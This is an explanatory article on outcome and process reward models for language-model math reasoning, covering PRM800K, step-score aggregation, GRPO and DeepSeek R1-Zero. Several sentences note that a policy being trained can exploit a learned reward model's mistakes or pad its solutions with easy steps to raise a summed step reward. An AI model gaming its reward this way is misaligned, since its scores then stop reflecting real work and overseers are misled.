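# Process and Outcome Reward Models for Multi-Step Reasoning in Language Models

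## What outcome and process rewards are

Outcome reward models and process reward models are programs that score a language model's written reasoning. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step separately. Researchers developed both on school mathematics, where a computer can compare the final answer with the known one. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists later uses of step scoring in programming, image understanding, robotics and software agents.

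These solutions are chains of thought, in which the model writes out its intermediate reasoning, usually line by line, before it gives an answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters on grade-school problems. It solved 20.6% of them when it wrote the steps first and 5.2% when it had to give the answer at once. But the model can make a mistake at any step. OpenAI, where Cobbe's group worked, explained in a post on the project that a model producing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another had no mechanism for correcting its own errors, so a solution that went wrong rarely recovered. That was a fair description of models in 2021, but many later models, trained by reinforcement learning, do go back and fix a bad line, which makes it harder to decide how much a wrong step should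 count.

The model that writes the solutions is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, applied this to written mathematics by treating each step as one action. The policy takes in the problem and the steps so far, and produces the next step. A reward model is a second model, nearly always a language model too, trained to supply the reward.

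### The two rewards, and the difference between a checker and a model

Write $x$ for the problem, $s_1, \dots, s_k$ for the steps of a solution, $a$ for its final answer and $a^*$ for the known correct answer. The usual outcome reward is

$$r_{\text{out}} = 1 \text{ if } a = a^*, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A single grade for the solution as a whole, from a human for instance, is an outcome reward as well. A process reward is a list of $k$ numbers, one for each step given everything before it:

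$$r_t = R(x, s_1, \dots, s_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, k.$$

The people who build the system choose what counts as one step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their policy to put each step on its own line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) split solutions into steps at blank lines in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

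The simplest source of an outcome reward is an answer checker, a short program that involves no learning. For mathematics, *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses a text-pattern match that returns 0 or 1. For code, the checker runs a set of tests. A checker needs the known answer or the tests, so it works on a training set but not on a new question whose answer nobody has.

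An outcome reward model (ORM) is a language model trained on many solutions and a checker's verdicts on them to predict the verdict from the text. Once trained, it needs only the problem and the solution, not a reference answer. However, it can misjudge whether the answer is correct in ways that comparing the answer with a reference cannot. The literature uses "outcome rewards" for both the checker's verdicts and the ORM's predictions, so it helps to check which one a reported result is based on.

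A process reward model (PRM) gives a score to each step. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, set out the standard training objectives, and they are nearly the same for both. If the ORM outputs a probability $r$ and the label is $y$ (1 for a correct solution, 0 for a wrong one), training minimises

$$-\left[\, y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r) \,\right],$$

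which is small when the model puts high probability on the right label. For a PRM the training program adds up the same expression over all the steps, each with a label of its own. Getting those step labels is the hard part, since no simple program can tell whether a line of informal reasoning is sound.

Here is a case where the two rewards part. A shop has three packs of 8 pencils and gives 6 pencils away; how many remain? A policy writes:

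- 3 × 8 = 26
- 26 − 6 = 18

The right answer is 18, because 3 × 8 is 24 and 24 − 6 is 18. Both lines of the solution are false, but the errors cancel. An answer checker gives the solution a score of 1, while a PRM that judges correctness should give both lines a low score. Uesato and colleagues call a wrong step in a solution with a right answer a trace error. They count these errors separately because checking the final answer filters out wrong answers but misses trace errors.

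### A verifier with a score at every token

The pencil solution would also enter an ORM's training data as a good example. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions in their own data reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and are still labeled correct. Most later ORMs are modeled on their verifier, which already blurs the distinction between scoring outcomes and scoring steps.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. The paper first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, stopping after two passes through the data because its samples became less varied with further training. It then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled them solely by whether the final answer was correct. It used these labels to train a second language model, the verifier, which differed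 only in applying a scale and an offset to its output for one reserved token to produce a score. At test time, the verifier scored 100 sampled solutions to each new problem, and the highest-scoring one was returned.

Cobbe and colleagues trained the verifier to predict the label of the whole solution after every token, rather than only at the end. They used squared error as the loss, which is smallest on average when the prediction equals the average label of all solutions that begin with the text so far. That average is the share of those solutions that end correctly. The verifier therefore learns to estimate the policy's chance of success from each point, even though only whole solutions are labeled. The paper accordingly describes the verifier as a "token-level value function".

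The per-token verifier learned more slowly but ended up ahead, while the version with a single score at the end soon began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues guessed that the extra predictions pushed the model to judge the reasoning throughout rather than memorise answers. Their further test weakens this explanation somewhat, because the end-only verifier reached a similar level when trained with dropout, a standard method that reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large policy, and suspected that it often relied on coarse cues rather than checking thoroughly.

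The 6-billion-parameter model with its verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain roughly equal to that from a thirtyfold increase in size. GSM8K has since become too easy to be a useful test of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report that by 2025 a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 96.7% on it by majority vote over eight samples, without a verifier.

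Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM the same way and used only its score at the final token. The ORM and PRM of Uesato and colleagues are even more alike. Both start from language models of the same design and output "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, so this type of ORM can also score a partial solution. However, its training labels record only whether the finished solution reached the right answer, while the PRM's labels record whether the steps so far are correct.

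### What a step score can mean

Suppose a model gives a step the score 0.9. That could be a claim about the step, about the future, or about a change.

It may mean that the step is probably correct. Lightman and colleagues wanted this when they paid people to label about 800,000 steps for their PRM800K dataset, as did Uesato and colleagues with their smaller set. The two groups labelled steps after a mistake differently. Suppose the second pencil line had read "26 − 6 = 20", a correct subtraction that starts from a wrong number. Uesato's annotators marked the first major mistake, and everything from there on counted as incorrect. Lightman's labelling stopped at the first bad step, so a line like this one would usually have got no label. The PRM800K instructions also required a "positive" step to move the solution forward, and a correct step that didn't was "neutral".

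The score may instead be the value of the partial solution, the probability that a given policy reaches the correct answer from there:

$$V_t = P_\pi(a = a^* \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t).$$

This value can be estimated with an answer checker, without understanding the step. The policy finishes the solution many times from that point, and the estimate is the fraction of these continuations, called rollouts, that reach the correct answer. The value depends on the policy as well as the text. If a solution contains the false line 3 × 8 = 26, a strong policy may correct the error, so the line can have a high value for that policy and a low value for a weaker one.

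Or the score may be the advantage of the step, the amount by which it raised or lowered the value:

$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}.$$

The pencil solution shows how much these can differ. The values below are invented and assume a policy that normally solves the problem eight times in ten.

| Point in the solution | Is the step correct? | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | – | 0.8 | – |
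| 3 × 8 = 26 | no | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| 26 − 6 = 18 | no | 1.0 | +0.9 |

After the first line, most rollouts would end with the answer 20, so the value drops sharply. The second line contains false arithmetic but restores the correct answer, so it has the highest possible value and a large positive advantage. The advantages add up to 0.2, which is the final result of 1 minus the starting value of 0.8. The same calculation works for any solution because the intermediate values cancel, so advantages divide the outcome among the steps. It is also common for a correct step to have little or no advantage. Setlur and colleagues mention a step that merely restates the question, which has an advantage of about zero because a policy succeeds as often after it as before.

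Papers call a model of any of these quantities a PRM. Zheng and colleagues define the step score as predicting "correctness, plausibility, or progress". Zhang and colleagues would reserve the term PRM for models that judge the current step and call those that predict future success "value models", but researchers have not generally adopted this distinction. Liu and colleagues, who sort PRMs by what their labels mean, even classify Zhang and colleagues' own labelling method as value-based, presumably because half of it consists of rollouts.

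Researchers disagree about what step rewards should measure. Setlur and colleagues hold that step rewards exist to help a policy find right answers, and that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one. On that view, it is a mistake to reward steps for being correct. Someone who wants solutions that a student can learn from is unlikely to accept this. Much of the disagreement over whether PRMs "work" comes from people using a model trained on one quantity, such as a step's correctness, to measure another, such as its usefulness in reaching the answer.

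### From step scores to one score

Comparing finished solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues take the product. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, then by the chain rule the product is the probability that every step is correct. Another option is the minimum, which scores a solution by its worst step. *VersaPRM* (2025) formally defines a PRM as a function from $k$ steps to $k$ scores between 0 and 1, and also lists the average and the last step's score as ways to combine them.

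These rules can rank the same solutions differently. For example, solution A might have five steps scored 0.9 each, while solution B has four steps scored 0.99 each and a middle step scored 0.65.

| | Product | Minimum | Average | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B: 0.99, 0.99, 0.65, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

A scores higher under the minimum, and B scores higher under every other rule. The product also penalizes longer solutions. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, and ten give 0.60. Lightman and colleagues noted this bias and thought it slight. On 500 competition problems, choosing among 1,860 solutions to each, they got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems. When they counted neutral steps as bad, the minimum led by two problems, so these results give no basis for preferring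 either rule.

The last-step rule is the natural choice if scores mean value, but it looks careless if they mean correctness, because it ignores every step but the last. Suppose a policy finds a problem hard, and the values along a good solution are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. By the end, the solution is very likely right, and the last-step rule scores it 0.9. Taking the product gives 0.135 and taking the minimum gives 0.3, because both rules penalize the solution for early uncertainty.

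Two studies from 2024 fit this reasoning. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) tested a PRM trained on success rates from rollouts and found that using the last step's score worked better than taking the product or minimum of the step scores. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last step's score did poorly for models trained on the human labels of PRM800K and much better for models trained on outcome labels or on labels computed from rollouts. Using only the last step's score makes a PRM work like an ORM in practice, yet the PRM in the first study still beat an actual ORM. The paper's proposed explanation is that training on every step gave the model a better internal representation of solutions, which helps even if the other step scores are ignored.

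Researchers don't consistently match the rule for combining step scores to the type of label. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compares six PRMs, using the product for those trained as yes-or-no classifiers and the minimum for those with real-valued scores. It justifies the minimum as the convention in the original papers. One of the classifiers is Math-Shepherd, whose labels come from rollouts, so the 2024 results would have suggested using the last step's score instead. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which studies problems with images, uses the geometric mean, the $k$-th root of the product, to remove the penalty for length. The geometric mean was best or nearly best when the PRM was used to choose among eight solutions, but most of the alternatives gave similar results. The choice of rule seems to matter most when the rule conflicts with what the scores mean.

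### What people do with the scores

The oldest use of these reward models is to choose among finished solutions. In best-of-N, the policy generates N solutions and the system returns the one with the highest score, as Cobbe and colleagues did with N = 100. A common variant, weighted voting, picks the final answer whose solutions have the highest total score. Either kind of reward model works here because the solutions are complete. Generating more samples can eventually hurt performance. The 6-billion-parameter system of Cobbe and colleagues improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined, which they attributed to the search finding incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

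Scores can also guide the search before a solution is complete. The system samples several possible next steps, keeps the highest-scoring ones and continues from those. This is usually done with beam search, which carries a fixed number of partial solutions forward. An answer checker cannot score partial solutions because they have no answer yet, so this kind of search needs a PRM, or an ORM trained to predict the outcome from partial text.

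Finally, the scores can be used to train the policy. With an outcome reward, the whole solution gets one score. Methods such as GRPO, which compares each sample with others for the same problem, apply that score to every token. Step scores let the training program treat a good opening and a bad ending differently. For their PRM, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one with the highest score, continued until the solution was complete, and then trained the policy to imitate the result. For their ORM, they sampled 96 whole solutions and kept the best. Training is more demanding of a reward model than selection is, because the policy changes in whatever direction raises the score, including toward solutions unlike any in the reward model's training data.

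## The case for rewarding each step

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known case for step rewards in 2023. They compared a PRM trained on human step labels with an ORM trained on final answers, and judged each by how often it picked a correct solution from a large set of samples, all generated by one fixed policy. In the paper, "process supervision" and "outcome supervision" refer to the labels used to train the reward model, not to rewards given to the policy.

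### The credit-assignment argument

Suppose a policy writes a twenty-step solution to a hard problem and gets the wrong answer. An ORM in training receives only the label "wrong" for that solution. The mistake could be in any of the twenty steps, and most of the others may be fine. The ORM has to learn from many such labels which kinds of step lead to failure. Reinforcement learning researchers call this credit assignment, the problem of dividing the credit or blame for a result among the actions that led to it. Lightman and colleagues argue that the problem is worst on hard questions, because most solutions to them contain an error somewhere and one more "wrong" label adds very little information. Step labels show exactly where the first mistake is and that the steps before it are correct.

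A rough calculation shows the difference in information, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a policy fails a problem 95 times in 100, learning that one more solution is wrong provides $-\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.07$ bits. Learning which of 20 steps contains the first error provides $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits if every position is equally likely, nearly sixty times as much. Real errors are more predictable, so the true advantage would be smaller. The label "right" would also provide 4.3 bits, but the ORM receives it for only 5 solutions in 100, and some of those will have reached the answer by luck.

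Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake partly to simplify the comparison between process and outcome supervision. For a correct solution, both kinds of label then show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where it is. Labels on later steps would have given the PRM a further advantage. Stopping early also keeps the amount of human work similar. Where there is no known answer to compare with, a person can only judge a solution by looking for its first mistake, so labelling the steps up to that point should take little more work than judging the whole solution. The argument is weaker in mathematics, because an answer checker can judge solutions without human work.

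### How OpenAI collected the step labels

The experiments used MATH, a set of competition problems considerably harder than GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues took the pretrained GPT-4, before any training on human preferences, and fine-tuned it on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then produced their policy by training this model briefly on correct solutions, solely to teach it the line-by-line format.

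People read the policy's solutions and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" covered correct steps that made no progress, as well as steps that were technically valid but misleading or unpromising. Having this label let the researchers decide later how to count those steps. The labellers could see the correct final answer because it sometimes helped them clear up their own misunderstandings. They didn't see a worked solution because it might have biased them toward one method.

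In the first phase, the labellers rated several alternatives for each next step, and could write their own if all of them were bad. Lightman and colleagues report that many alternatives were repetitive and that some solutions got stuck in endless sequences of reasonable steps that made no progress. The work was slow, and this phase produced only about 40,000 labels, 5% of the total. In the second phase, the labellers read complete solutions that the policy had written in advance.

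Before that phase, every labeller rated 30 test questions on which the researchers had marked the errors themselves. Only people who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. The researchers included more test questions during the work and removed labellers whose quality slipped too far. A threshold of 75% isn't strict, so the labels probably contain a fair number of mistakes.

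The raw collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Excluding quality-control items and tasks that labellers could not complete leaves about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. MATH has only 7,500 training problems, so the researchers moved 4,500 of its test problems into the training set and kept the remaining 500 for testing.

The PRM predicts the label as a single token at the end of each step, so one pass over a solution scores every step. In the results below, a solution's score is the product of its step scores, with neutral steps counted as positive.

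The paper shows examples of the PRM's successes and failures. In one solution, the policy divides 91 by 3 and writes 31, and the PRM detects the error. In another problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that both bags end up with the same contents. The policy counts five ways for this to happen, one for each colour, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either one. The PRM misses this error.

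### Choosing which solutions to label

Labels on obvious errors teach a PRM little. Lightman and colleagues therefore used active learning, choosing the examples to label by how much the model was likely to learn from them. They scored the policy's solutions with their latest PRM and sent the labellers mostly "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which had a high score but a wrong final answer. The wrong answer implies a mistake somewhere, and the high score means the PRM missed it. They repeated this for ten rounds in the second phase, training a new PRM for each. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

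To estimate the gain from active learning, the researchers ran a simulation with small models, using the large PRM instead of human labellers. A small PRM trained on one solution per problem scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions selected for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring wrong answers and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. The researchers fitted lines to the results with and without this selection and estimated from the slopes that active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling at random.

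That estimate is loose. The model trained on the largest selected set, 200 solutions per problem, scored slightly below the trend line, perhaps because choosing 200 out of 1,000 leaves little room to be selective. The simulation also used the same model to select solutions throughout. When Lightman and colleagues retrained that model between rounds, as they had done while collecting the human labels, the process became unstable for reasons they could not find, and the final reward models were no better. They could not afford to measure the gain from selection for PRM800K itself.

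Selecting convincing wrong answers also requires knowing which answers are wrong, so the method doesn't work for problems without an answer checker. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, select by uncertainty instead. Their PRM has several output layers on one shared language model. They send a solution to a strong language model for labelling if the layers disagree, or are unsure on average, about any step up to the first one that the PRM marks as wrong. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this matched the results of labelling the whole pool with half the labelling. The 2.6-fold and twofold savings come from set-ups too different to compare, but both suggest that many of the step labels in a randomly chosen set are redundant.

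### The large experiment

Choosing from 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems, the PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the ORM for 72.4%. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no reward model, got 69.6%. The PRM was ahead at every number of samples, and its lead grew with more samples. Weighted voting made no noticeable difference.

Lightman and colleagues also sorted the problems into five groups by how often the policy solved them, and the PRM performed best in all five. On the easiest group, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of samples increased, but the PRM did not. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues had shown a similar decline on GSM8K.

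At the other extreme, one problem asks for the simplest form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The policy solved it about once in a thousand attempts, so about two of the 1,860 solutions should be correct. The PRM ranked a correct one first, while majority voting would have almost no chance of choosing one. The researchers describe their examples as cherry-picked, so this one shows that a PRM can find a rare correct solution, but not how often it does.

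The PRM's 5.8-point lead over the ORM doesn't settle whether rewarding each step is better, because the two reward models were trained on very different data. The ORM's training set had 100 random solutions per problem, over ten times as many as the PRM's, and the sets didn't overlap. The PRM's set was mostly convincing wrong answers. Training the ORM on that set alone would have put it at a disadvantage because so few of the solutions were right, and adding random solutions didn't improve the ORM. The labels also differed in quality, since the ORM's came from an answer checker, which misses trace errors, and the PRM's came from people who had read the steps. The PRM's lead might therefore come from better-chosen solutions or cleaner labels, and have little to do with labels that show where the errors are.

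### A comparison on equal data

To separate these explanations, Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with models pretrained with about 200 times less compute. A small policy generated between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. The reward models in each comparison were trained on the same solutions and differed only in the labels they received. Human labels on this scale would have cost too much, so the large PRM supplied them. A step counted as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative.

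| Reward model | Label | Labeller |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | Each step is right or wrong, up to the first wrong one | Large PRM |
| ORM | The solution is right if every step is right | Large PRM |
| ORM | The solution is right if the final answer is right | Answer checker |

Each reward model then chose among 500 solutions to every test problem. The PRM beat both ORMs at every training set size. The ORM trained on labels from the large PRM also clearly beat the one trained on labels from the answer checker. The researchers attributed this difference to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

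The comparison between the PRM and the better of the two ORMs is the one that bears on credit assignment. Both learned from the same solutions, and the same model had judged the steps, so the gap must come from the information about where the first error is, not from active learning or cleaner labels. This is much better evidence for the argument than the headline result of 78.2%.

The experiment has weaknesses too. The labeller was a model that made mistakes, and it had learned from solutions by the large policy but was grading those of a small one. It is also debatable which ORM is the fairer comparison. Lightman and colleagues prefer the one trained on labels from the large PRM, because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of right answers reached by wrong reasoning, but they invite readers to decide. For someone building a system for mathematics, the realistic alternative to a PRM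 is surely the ORM trained on labels from an answer checker, which cost almost nothing.

Uesato and colleagues had earlier found that the two kinds of supervision led to similar final-answer accuracy on grade-school problems, but they had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, about a fiftieth of the number in PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues attribute that similarity to scale, because in their small-scale experiment a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and the PRM did better when both kinds of supervision were plentiful. This explanation is plausible, though the two studies also used different policies and problems of different difficulty.

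### Fresh exam questions

GPT-4's pretraining data probably included some MATH problems, since people discuss them online. Lightman and colleagues therefore also tested the large reward models on questions from American exams published after OpenAI had compiled that data. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which secondary-school students take for university credit, and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

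| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives the number of questions as 224, but the counts in its table add up to 234. The methods rank in the same order overall as on MATH. However, the ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC questions. The PRM was best on every exam, but some of its leads were small. It got two more questions right than majority voting on AP Physics, and three or four more than the ORM on the AMC questions. The test supports the claim that a PRM still works after a moderate change of subject, but it is too small to show how large the benefit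 is.

### Is the location of the error really necessary?

An ORM might be able to work out the location for itself, given enough whole-solution labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a result of this kind. They assume that each step has a true reward and that the learner sees only the total for each solution. The learner then looks for the step rewards whose sums best fit those totals. For any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated average reward is, up to a constant, at most

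$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of solutions in the data and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions that the learner considers. $C$ measures how well the data cover what $\pi$ does. It is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes a given step in a given situation and how often the policy that produced the data does. The error grows with a power of $H$ and not exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome supervision does worse in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms and not a lack of information in the labels.

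This reply to the credit-assignment argument is weaker than it may seem. A power of $H$ can still be large. With $C$ unchanged, going from 5 steps to 20 requires 64 times as many solutions for the same guarantee. $C$ is also likely to be huge for written reasoning. If the situation is everything written so far, then the last step and its situation together make up the whole solution. $C$ is then as large as the corresponding ratio for whole solutions, which, as Jia and colleagues note, researchers usually consider prohibitively large. The theorem does show that learning step rewards from outcomes is possible in principle.

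Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) give a practical example in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They used only 3,200 whole-solution labels to train a verifier that reasons before it judges. It scored 85.2 out of 100 at finding the first wrong step, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K, but the two had different base models, and the verifier's already scored 60.3 without the training.

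### Limits of the 2023 results

Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, which they call a natural next step. Their results therefore don't show that training on the PRM's scores would improve a policy, or that the PRM would stay reliable as the policy learned to raise those scores. They also measured success only by the final answer. They did not count how many of the chosen solutions had sound reasoning throughout, although they present sound reasoning as a benefit of step rewards.

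OpenAI tested only mathematics in depth, with just 105 questions on chemistry and physics. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work, acknowledges that nobody knew how far the results would generalise. It claims that, "at least in the math domain", process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the method OpenAI considers safer also performs better.

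Cost was the most immediate obstacle to following this approach. Duan and colleagues call step-level annotation "prohibitively expensive", and many later groups turned to automatically generated labels. OpenAI's release of PRM800K let others train on step-level labels without paying for annotation, but the dataset covers only MATH problems and solutions by one policy from 2023.

MATH has since become too easy to separate the leading models. In January 2026, Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a ranking based on 500 MATH problems, had Gemini 3 Pro first with 96.4%, followed by Grok 4 with 96.2% and GPT-5 with 96.0%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models and notes that models may have trained on the problems, which have been public for years. The best current models have less than four points left to gain on this test, so comparing reward models with them could not show a 5.8-point lead for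 one over another.

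## The case for rewarding only the final answer

The case for outcome rewards comes mostly from training the policy itself, whereas the 2023 experiments kept the policy fixed and used reward models to choose among its solutions. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that had learned to solve competition problems without step labels or a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature*, describes the model and concludes that this kind of training depends on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power rather than large-scale human annotation.

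The first argument for rewarding only the final answer is that, once someone has collected problems with known answers, checking another solution takes almost no work. The R1-Zero run sampled 512 solutions for each of 10,400 policy updates, or about 5.3 million in all, roughly seventy times the number of labelled solutions in PRM800K. A checker also has no learned weights whose mistakes a policy could exploit, so it is hard to game. Guo and colleagues also suspected that human examples limit a policy, since people's written solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that led to them. If only the answer counts, the policy can learn whichever approach succeeds most often.

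### How GRPO works

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, which it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual method until then, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model alongside the policy to predict future reward at every token. That model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token of a solution receives a reward. GRPO needs no such model because it compares several solutions to the same problem.

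The training program takes a problem, samples $G$ solutions from the current policy and gives each one a reward $r_i$. It then computes an advantage for each solution:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If the policy generates eight solutions and two are right, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right solution gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$.

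| Right solutions out of 8 | Advantage of a right solution | Advantage of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard problem gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure on an easy one gets a large negative advantage. If all eight solutions to a problem fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

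The program then changes the policy's weights $\theta$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online book on training language models, gives the general form of the update, which in GRPO's case is

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}).$$

The gradient for a token is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. GRPO applies the same advantage $A_i$ to every token of the solution. It also limits how far one batch of samples can change a token's probability and penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference copy.

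DeepSeekMath's version of GRPO averages over the tokens of each solution, so a wrong solution of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong solution of 100 tokens gets. This may be one reason for the bias toward longer responses that *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) lists among GRPO's weaknesses.

Giving every token the same advantage rewards some wrong lines and penalises some correct ones, but these mistakes tend to average out over many samples. If the pencil solution with two false lines were one of the two right answers above, both of its lines would get +1.73. A correct first line in a solution that later goes wrong would get −0.58. Suppose five of the eight solutions begin with 3 × 8 = 24, and two of those five reach the right answer. The other three begin with 3 × 8 = 26, and all of them fail. The correct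 line's advantages, two of +1.73 and three of −0.58, add up to about +1.7, while the false line's add up to about −1.7. The policy becomes more likely to write the correct line, even though nobody has judged either one. This works best when solutions share lines, or at least similar kinds of line. In a long solution with one bad step among hundreds, the signal about that step is much weaker.

### DeepSeek's own comparison in 2024

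*DeepSeekMath* also includes a version of GRPO with process rewards. A PRM scores every step of every solution in a group, and the program normalises all the scores together using their mean and standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. For example, if a group contains two solutions with step scores of (1, 1) and (1, 0), the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a score of 1 becomes +0.58 and a score of 0 becomes −1.73.

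| | Tokens in step 1 | Tokens in step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores 1, 1 | +1.15 | +0.58 |
| Step scores 1, 0 | −1.15 | −1.73 |

With outcome rewards, every token of the first solution would get +1 and every token of the second −1. Process rewards penalise the bad step more than the good step before it, consistent with the credit-assignment argument. But the good step still gets a negative advantage because a bad one followed it. The sum of step rewards also grows with the number of well-scored steps, so a policy might increase its reward by adding easy steps.

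On a policy with 1.3 billion parameters, the version with process rewards did better on two benchmarks. Both versions beat a simpler method that trains the policy to imitate only its own correct answers. The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't include a table of scores.

This comparison favours step rewards, but it doesn't test the position that DeepSeek took a year later. Both versions used learned reward models, so step rewards beat an ORM, not an answer checker. The imitation method did use a checker, but it also used the rewards differently from GRPO, so the experiment can't show how GRPO would have done with a checker. DeepSeekMath already raised concerns about unreliable rewards, estimating that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K were wrong even though trained annotators had produced them.

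### What R1-Zero learned

For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. For mathematics, the policy had to put its answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a rule compared it with the known answer. For programming, the policy's code had to pass a set of tests. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning between the required tags, and it had the same weight as the answer reward. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem.

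The main test was AIME 2024, an American invitational competition for strong secondary-school students. R1-Zero's accuracy on it rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and majority voting raised this to 86.7%. Its solutions also became longer, and it more often checked earlier lines and tried a different approach. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that good reasoning habits can develop without anyone teaching them.

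The base model's pretraining data probably already contained examples of such habits. Guo and colleagues say that the data included a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made existing patterns more common instead of producing new ones. To check this, they trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, so its training data could not have included o1's reasoning. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. This gain is far smaller than R1-Zero's.

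*DeepSeekMath* reports a related limitation. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of majority voting but not the chance that at least one of several samples was right. The researchers concluded that training had made the model better at producing answers it could already find, but had not given it new abilities. Their experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, a modest set of problems and learned rewards, so the finding may not carry over to R1-Zero's much longer training.

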